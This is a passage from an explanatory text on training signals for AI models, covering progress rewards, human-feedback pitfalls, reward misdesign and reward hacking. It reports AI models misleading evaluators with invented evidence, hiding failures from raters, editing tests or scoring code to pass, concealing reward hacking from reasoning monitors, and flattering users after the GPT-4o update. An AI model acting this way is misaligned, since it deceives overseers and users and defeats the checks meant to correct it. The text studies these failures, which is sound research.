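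One recommended prover makes several attempts with the current policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability p, at least one of four attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A step that raises p from 10% to 20% raises the prover's chance of success from 34% to 59%, while a step that raises p from 80% to 90% adds only 0.15 of a percentage point. The method therefore rewards progress most on problems that the policy seldom solves. A prover can also be weaker than the policy it helps, as long as largely the same steps help both succeed.

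In their experiments, reinforcement learning with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome-supervised reward model, and the policies' final accuracy was more than six percentage points higher. Using progress to guide a search among possible solutions gave accuracy more than eight points higher than using the outcome-supervised model.

The full guarantee of the 1999 theorem doesn't apply to this algorithm, because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress and add this to the expected outcome, much as COACH uses a trainer's praise for a single action. If the algorithm instead added up all later progress, as is usual, the intermediate values would cancel and the average update would point in the same direction as with the outcome alone. Crediting each step separately lets the bonus change what the policy tries, but the policy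 may also come to favour steps that suit the prover better than itself, so the two have to agree reasonably well.

This is important evidence for the third position in the dispute about the 2017 results. Here a program rewards progress before success, which was supposed to be the special contribution of human judges. It uses only the true reward, and the policy learns faster. But the method needs some successful attempts to start from. If no continuation ever reaches the answer, the value and the progress are zero everywhere, whereas a person might still recognise a promising approach.

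### More approval without more correct answers

Human judges caused a different problem when they evaluated whole answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on signals representing human approval, then asked people to evaluate the models' outputs on tasks with known answers.

The first task was a reading test. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The second task was programming, for which there were too few human judgements to fit a reward model. The researchers watched how people evaluated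 programs and found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. To simulate these checks without human labels, they set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated almost as well with people's verdicts (0.59) as those verdicts did with each other (0.63).

The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to evaluate each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The evaluators did not know whether the model wrote an answer before or after training, and they earned more for correct evaluations.

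| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before training. In the first row, the evaluators' error rate after training was higher than random guessing would give. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more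 tests for them.

Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable statistics and quotations. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

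A control experiment used the same training method with the true reward. The reading model was rewarded only for a correct answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Wrong answers fooled evaluators much less often than after training on the approval signals. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the training reward was at fault, not their implementation of reinforcement learning.

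The result is stronger evidence against human judgement than AlphaGo Zero's victories, because it compares the true reward with a substitute for approval on the same task. The evidence is limited because the models had about 7 billion parameters and the researchers did not collect fresh labels during training, a step that had helped in the Atari games. The programming result is also partly due to incomplete tests, which a model can game whether or not the tests imitate people. The reading model trained on the true reward learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, so evaluators often marked that they were unsure.

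### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

The programs' evaluators could in principle have read every line, but in other cases raters can't see everything that matters. OpenAI's 2017 blog post on human preferences describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

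Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but compares estimated returns instead of actual ones. The rater sees some observations, considers which behaviour could have produced them, and averages the return over the possibilities. With enough labels, training then finds the policy with the highest average estimate, where

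average estimate = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

A policy can raise this sum by achieving more, by hiding failures or by drawing attention to successes.

Two agents might each install software and show a rater the log, with success worth 1 and failure 0. The first succeeds 60% of the time and its log shows every error, so the rater's average estimate is 0.6. The second succeeds only 50% of the time but suppresses error messages, so its log is always clean. The rater believes from experience that 80% of clean logs mean success, and therefore estimates 0.8 for every run. Across all runs, overestimating the failures adds an average of 0.4 to the estimate, and underestimating the successes subtracts an average of 0.1. Training therefore favours the second agent. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

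Underestimating an agent can also do harm. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time but prints nothing, the rater may estimate its return at only 0.5. Another agent that spends effort on a long, reassuring log might have a true return of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.8. Training then favours the second agent, although its true return is lower. The researchers call this overjustification, and they prove conditions under which training on partial observations must lead to one of these failures or both.

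Both failures can occur even when raters are careful. The rater in the example draws a reasonable conclusion from the log, but it is wrong because the new agent produces clean logs in a way that earlier agents did not. A developer who knows exactly what the raters can see, and how they interpret it, can sometimes recover the true reward from their choices. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases several different rewards would have produced the same choices, so the developer cannot determine which is right, however many labels are collected. Christiano and colleagues had avoided a simple version of this problem by dropping the torque penalty.

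Reasoning models raise the same issue, because a judge of the written steps doesn't see the computation that produced them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that shows what can happen when training puts pressure on those steps.

Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features track the actual number of hacks, hacks the model did not mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning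 caused the drop.

A person who marks down suspicious reasoning could have the same effect. Process feedback would then reduce the number of solutions that look dishonest without removing the dishonest ones. Uesato and Lightman's teams had less of this problem because they were checking whether the written steps were mathematically correct. A proof that contains only correct steps is correct whatever computation produced it, but an acceptable statement of intent doesn't guarantee that a solution is honest.

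### Which signal developers use

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the first openly published reasoning model of its kind mainly on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reward for a preliminary version, R1-Zero, as

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

with equal weight for both. For mathematics, the accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer, written in a specified place, is correct. The format reward depends on whether the response follows the required layout. The team used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. This is Karpathy's worry about the imaginary Go program, reached from practical experience. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions a second reason, which is that a reward model has to be trained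 as well and complicates the process.

An outcome reward for a long solution sounds like the sparse rewards that defeated earlier agents. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, reduces the difficulty by comparing several answers to the same problem. From each answer's reward it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

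If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, which doesn't identify the step that made the answer right or wrong. Over many problems, helpful steps appear more often in the right answers. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek's method worked because the starting model had already learned enough from text to solve some problems.

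*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this comparison within groups as one reason R1 did not need step rewards. It also argues that R1 learned to correct its own mistakes because no step rewards controlled its reasoning in detail. This argument may hold for a judge that penalizes every wrong step, but it applies less to progress rewards, which give credit for correcting an error, as in the earlier example.

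DeepSeek returned to human preferences in the last stage of training R1. R1-Zero had solved problems well but mixed languages and was hard to read, a weakness similar to the unconvincing explanations in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek then trained the model on reasoning by reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards, and fine-tuned it again. In the last stage, it added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety but kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. The survey suggests that the preference rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

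Published accounts suggest that developers train mathematical and programming ability mainly with checkable outcomes, and use learned preferences for qualities that no checker measures. This is still the best-documented way to train a strong reasoning model, but developers of closed models disclose less. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, about a predecessor of Gemini 4, lists human preference data alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but doesn't specify how much each contributed. The published accounts also don't show that the strongest models use no process rewards.

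Some work still uses step judges, but people label fewer of the steps. The judge in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), for instance, is a small language model trained on verdicts from a larger one, Gemini 3 Pro, which could see the correct final answer. The judge scores reasoning but isn't used to train a policy, so no policy learns to exploit it.

Rubrics extend rewards to tasks where an answer is neither simply right nor wrong. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular question. For a medical question, one criterion might require the answer to mention a dangerous drug interaction, and another might forbid a certain recommendation. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training with these rewards produced better medical answers than training with a single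 overall rating from the judge. This fits Lightman and colleagues' result that a judge gives more useful labels when it considers the parts of an answer separately. A rubric can also draw on human expertise without requiring a person to rate every answer. But the reward depends on the quality of both the list and the model that applies it, and a policy can still learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without providing what the expert wanted.

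## When the true reward is not the intended goal

Anyone who writes a reward may leave out something important. In Go, the score and the goal are the same because the aim is to win, but most other scores only approximate what their designers want. An agent trained on human labels may therefore come closer to the goal than one trained on the score, even if it earns fewer points.

### Behaviour that has no score

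Some behaviours have no existing score. Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Teaching HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg took 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent needed about 1,300 to learn to keep level with other cars, and changes in the background still confused it.

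OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

A robot trained on this reward did flip, but OpenAI considered the result a lot less elegant. The formula rewards spinning backwards, especially high off the ground, and has no term for landing upright. Someone comparing two clips can take the landing into account without defining it. Still, this was a single task, and OpenAI's researchers were judging their own work with no score to confirm their impression.

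### How experts get rewards wrong

Experts can choose the wrong reward even when the goal is simple and known. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated hungry and thirsty animal. The goal was for the animal to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm and set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the goal for at least one placement of the food and water.

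One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at almost every step. The food can be nine steps away, and the animal has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. A thirsty animal can't eat, and it loses a point per step until it returns to the water.

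Most participants (83%) set the rewards by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The people who trained virtual dogs made the same mistake when they praised each correct step of a loop. Reward pits can therefore come from experts' code as well as from human feedback. Every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone, so the participants could have avoided the problem, yet all but one of them added other rewards.

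A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning and ranked them by how well the animal did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. So if human labels beat a written reward, the reward may just suit a different learner, as on Enduro, where DQN could learn from the points but A3C could not.

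Driving is harder to score because a reward has to weigh progress against safety. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning and calculates the total reward for a whole drive in the nine papers where this was possible. Seven of those nine rewards give a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

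Even a reward that ranks these outcomes correctly can tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing loses 50. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving is worth more than staying parked whenever

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0

This holds for any p above one third, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly two trips in three. To rule out driving with more than one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million points. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

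An engineer might deliberately set a low crash penalty, because an untrained car that loses a million points for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. However, all eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

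Knox and colleagues recommend checking rewards against judgements almost anyone can make, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. But comparisons alone may not determine how large the penalty for crashing should be. If people prefer whichever drive turned out better, we can't tell from their labels how much risk they would accept, just as we couldn't tell from labels based on partial return whether a gamble was worth taking.

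### From word overlap to human preferences, and partway back

Researchers who trained models to write summaries used to rely on ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the new one. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news article summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Training with a reward learned from the ratings produced summaries that people rated significantly higher.

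Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this on a larger scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with posts from Reddit and the posters' own summaries as references. They fitted reward models to human comparisons, then used the reward models to train language models. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate the references.

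The researchers sampled many summaries and kept the one that scored highest, either by ROUGE or by a reward model. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by models trained to imitate reference summaries, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. This is probably because that model's summaries were often better than the references, so resembling a reference no longer indicated quality.

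This experiment measured success by people's preferences, which ROUGE only approximated. The reward model was also an approximation, and policies trained harder against an early version over-optimised it. Labellers in an earlier project had approved of summaries that researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers and monitored their choices. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

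Better references have since made word overlap competitive again. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts matching sequences of up to four words. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 74.2% of pairs, only a few percentage points less than strong reward models. Always choosing the longer answer matched users on 65.1% of pairs, while BLEU with a single reference from a very small model matched them on 60.9%.

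The researchers then trained three models to follow instructions, using either BLEU or a reward model fitted to preferences. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with another language model as the judge.

| Model | Before training | Trained on BLEU | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

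Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the alternative in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%.

The training behind this result still relied on human judgement. About 45% of the reference answers in the main experiments were human-written, and most of the others came from models such as ChatGPT, which had learned from human preferences. BLEU passed that judgement on with little computation. The models also trained for only a single pass over 5,000 prompts, which may have been too short for them to find answers that match the references without being useful.

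### Programs that pass the tests

A test suite measures a program's behaviour more directly than word overlap measures the quality of a text, but a model can still pass the tests without doing the intended task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed its programming tasks to be hard to cheat on. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers still raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by obtaining an existing solution.

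*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* ran OpenAI's o3 ten times on one of these tasks, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. An automated judge classified all ten runs as reward hacking. In one message, o3 wrote, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) documents similar exploits in a broad set of newer models that can run code and edit files.

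These studies observed finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused the behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the effect of training by using reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks with rewards it could hack. The model then received new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Some versions had first gone through character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of rules or values, but they still hacked.

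Code can also pass its tests without cheating and still not be good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human programmers, they couldn't revise their work after criticism, so METR doesn't consider the result a fundamental limit on their abilities.

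Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject other correct solutions. When a test used in training rejects good work, the model misses some reward and may learn more slowly or avoid a valid approach. If the test accepts bad work that is easier to produce, further training makes the bad work more common.

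### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says that the company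 focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its general evaluations looked good. A small group of users also tried the model, and their ratings and choices suggested that they liked it. These checks relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training, so they shared its bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

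Users know better than any program whether an answer pleased them, but their approval is still a proxy for whether it helped them. The testers' doubts also came from human judgement, but the testers were considering how the model should behave in general, whereas a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

A signal's error rate is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model with a low error rate on its data can still produce a bad policy. A low enough error rate does guarantee a good policy, but developers may not be able to achieve it.

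Suppose a language model normally makes an honest attempt at a programming task and succeeds 70% of the time. It could instead write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, or write a faulty program with a convincing explanation. A rater reads each answer without running the code and misjudges one honest attempt in five. The table gives invented success rates under each signal.

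| Behaviour | Does the job | Passes the tests | Rater approves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 70% | 70% | 62% | 56% |
| Code that recognises the tests | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Faulty program, convincing explanation | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

At the start of training, almost every attempt is honest, so the tests are nearly always right, while the rater is wrong 20% of the time. But training on the tests alone would teach the model to recognise them, and training on approval alone would teach it to write convincing explanations. The rater would be the better training signal, despite making far more mistakes, if the model were too weak to write a convincing explanation, and the tests would be better if it couldn't recognise them. Rewarding only programs that pass the tests and get the rater's approval favours honest attempts, at least until the model learns to get dishonest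 programs past both.

This explains why human labels suited the backflip. The robot could exploit the formula by spinning without a good landing, but it was unlikely to mislead someone who could see the whole movement. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model could invent evidence that people had no time to check, but this couldn't change the answer key. People also can't see some things, such as torques in a video, and sometimes judge differently from the score, such as by marking down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge. Whether these limits and differences matter depends on whether the policy can gain from them.

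Developers can also keep a written reward and use comparisons to correct the errors a policy has found. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) follows a similar idea. In one of its tasks, the written reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody can join the motorway and slow it down.

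Their method trains a policy on the written reward, then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. It fits a correction to these comparisons and adds it to the reward:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

The method tries to leave the written reward unchanged where it agrees with a comparison. Where they disagree, the method mostly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising the reward for the preferred one. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process, so the labels cover whatever the current policy is exploiting.

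The researchers tested this on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world. After two rounds of repair, the method outperformed learning a reward from comparisons alone in three of the four tasks and matched it in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative that had no access to the true reward. All the labels were synthetic, so human raters' blind spots and habits did not affect the result. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.
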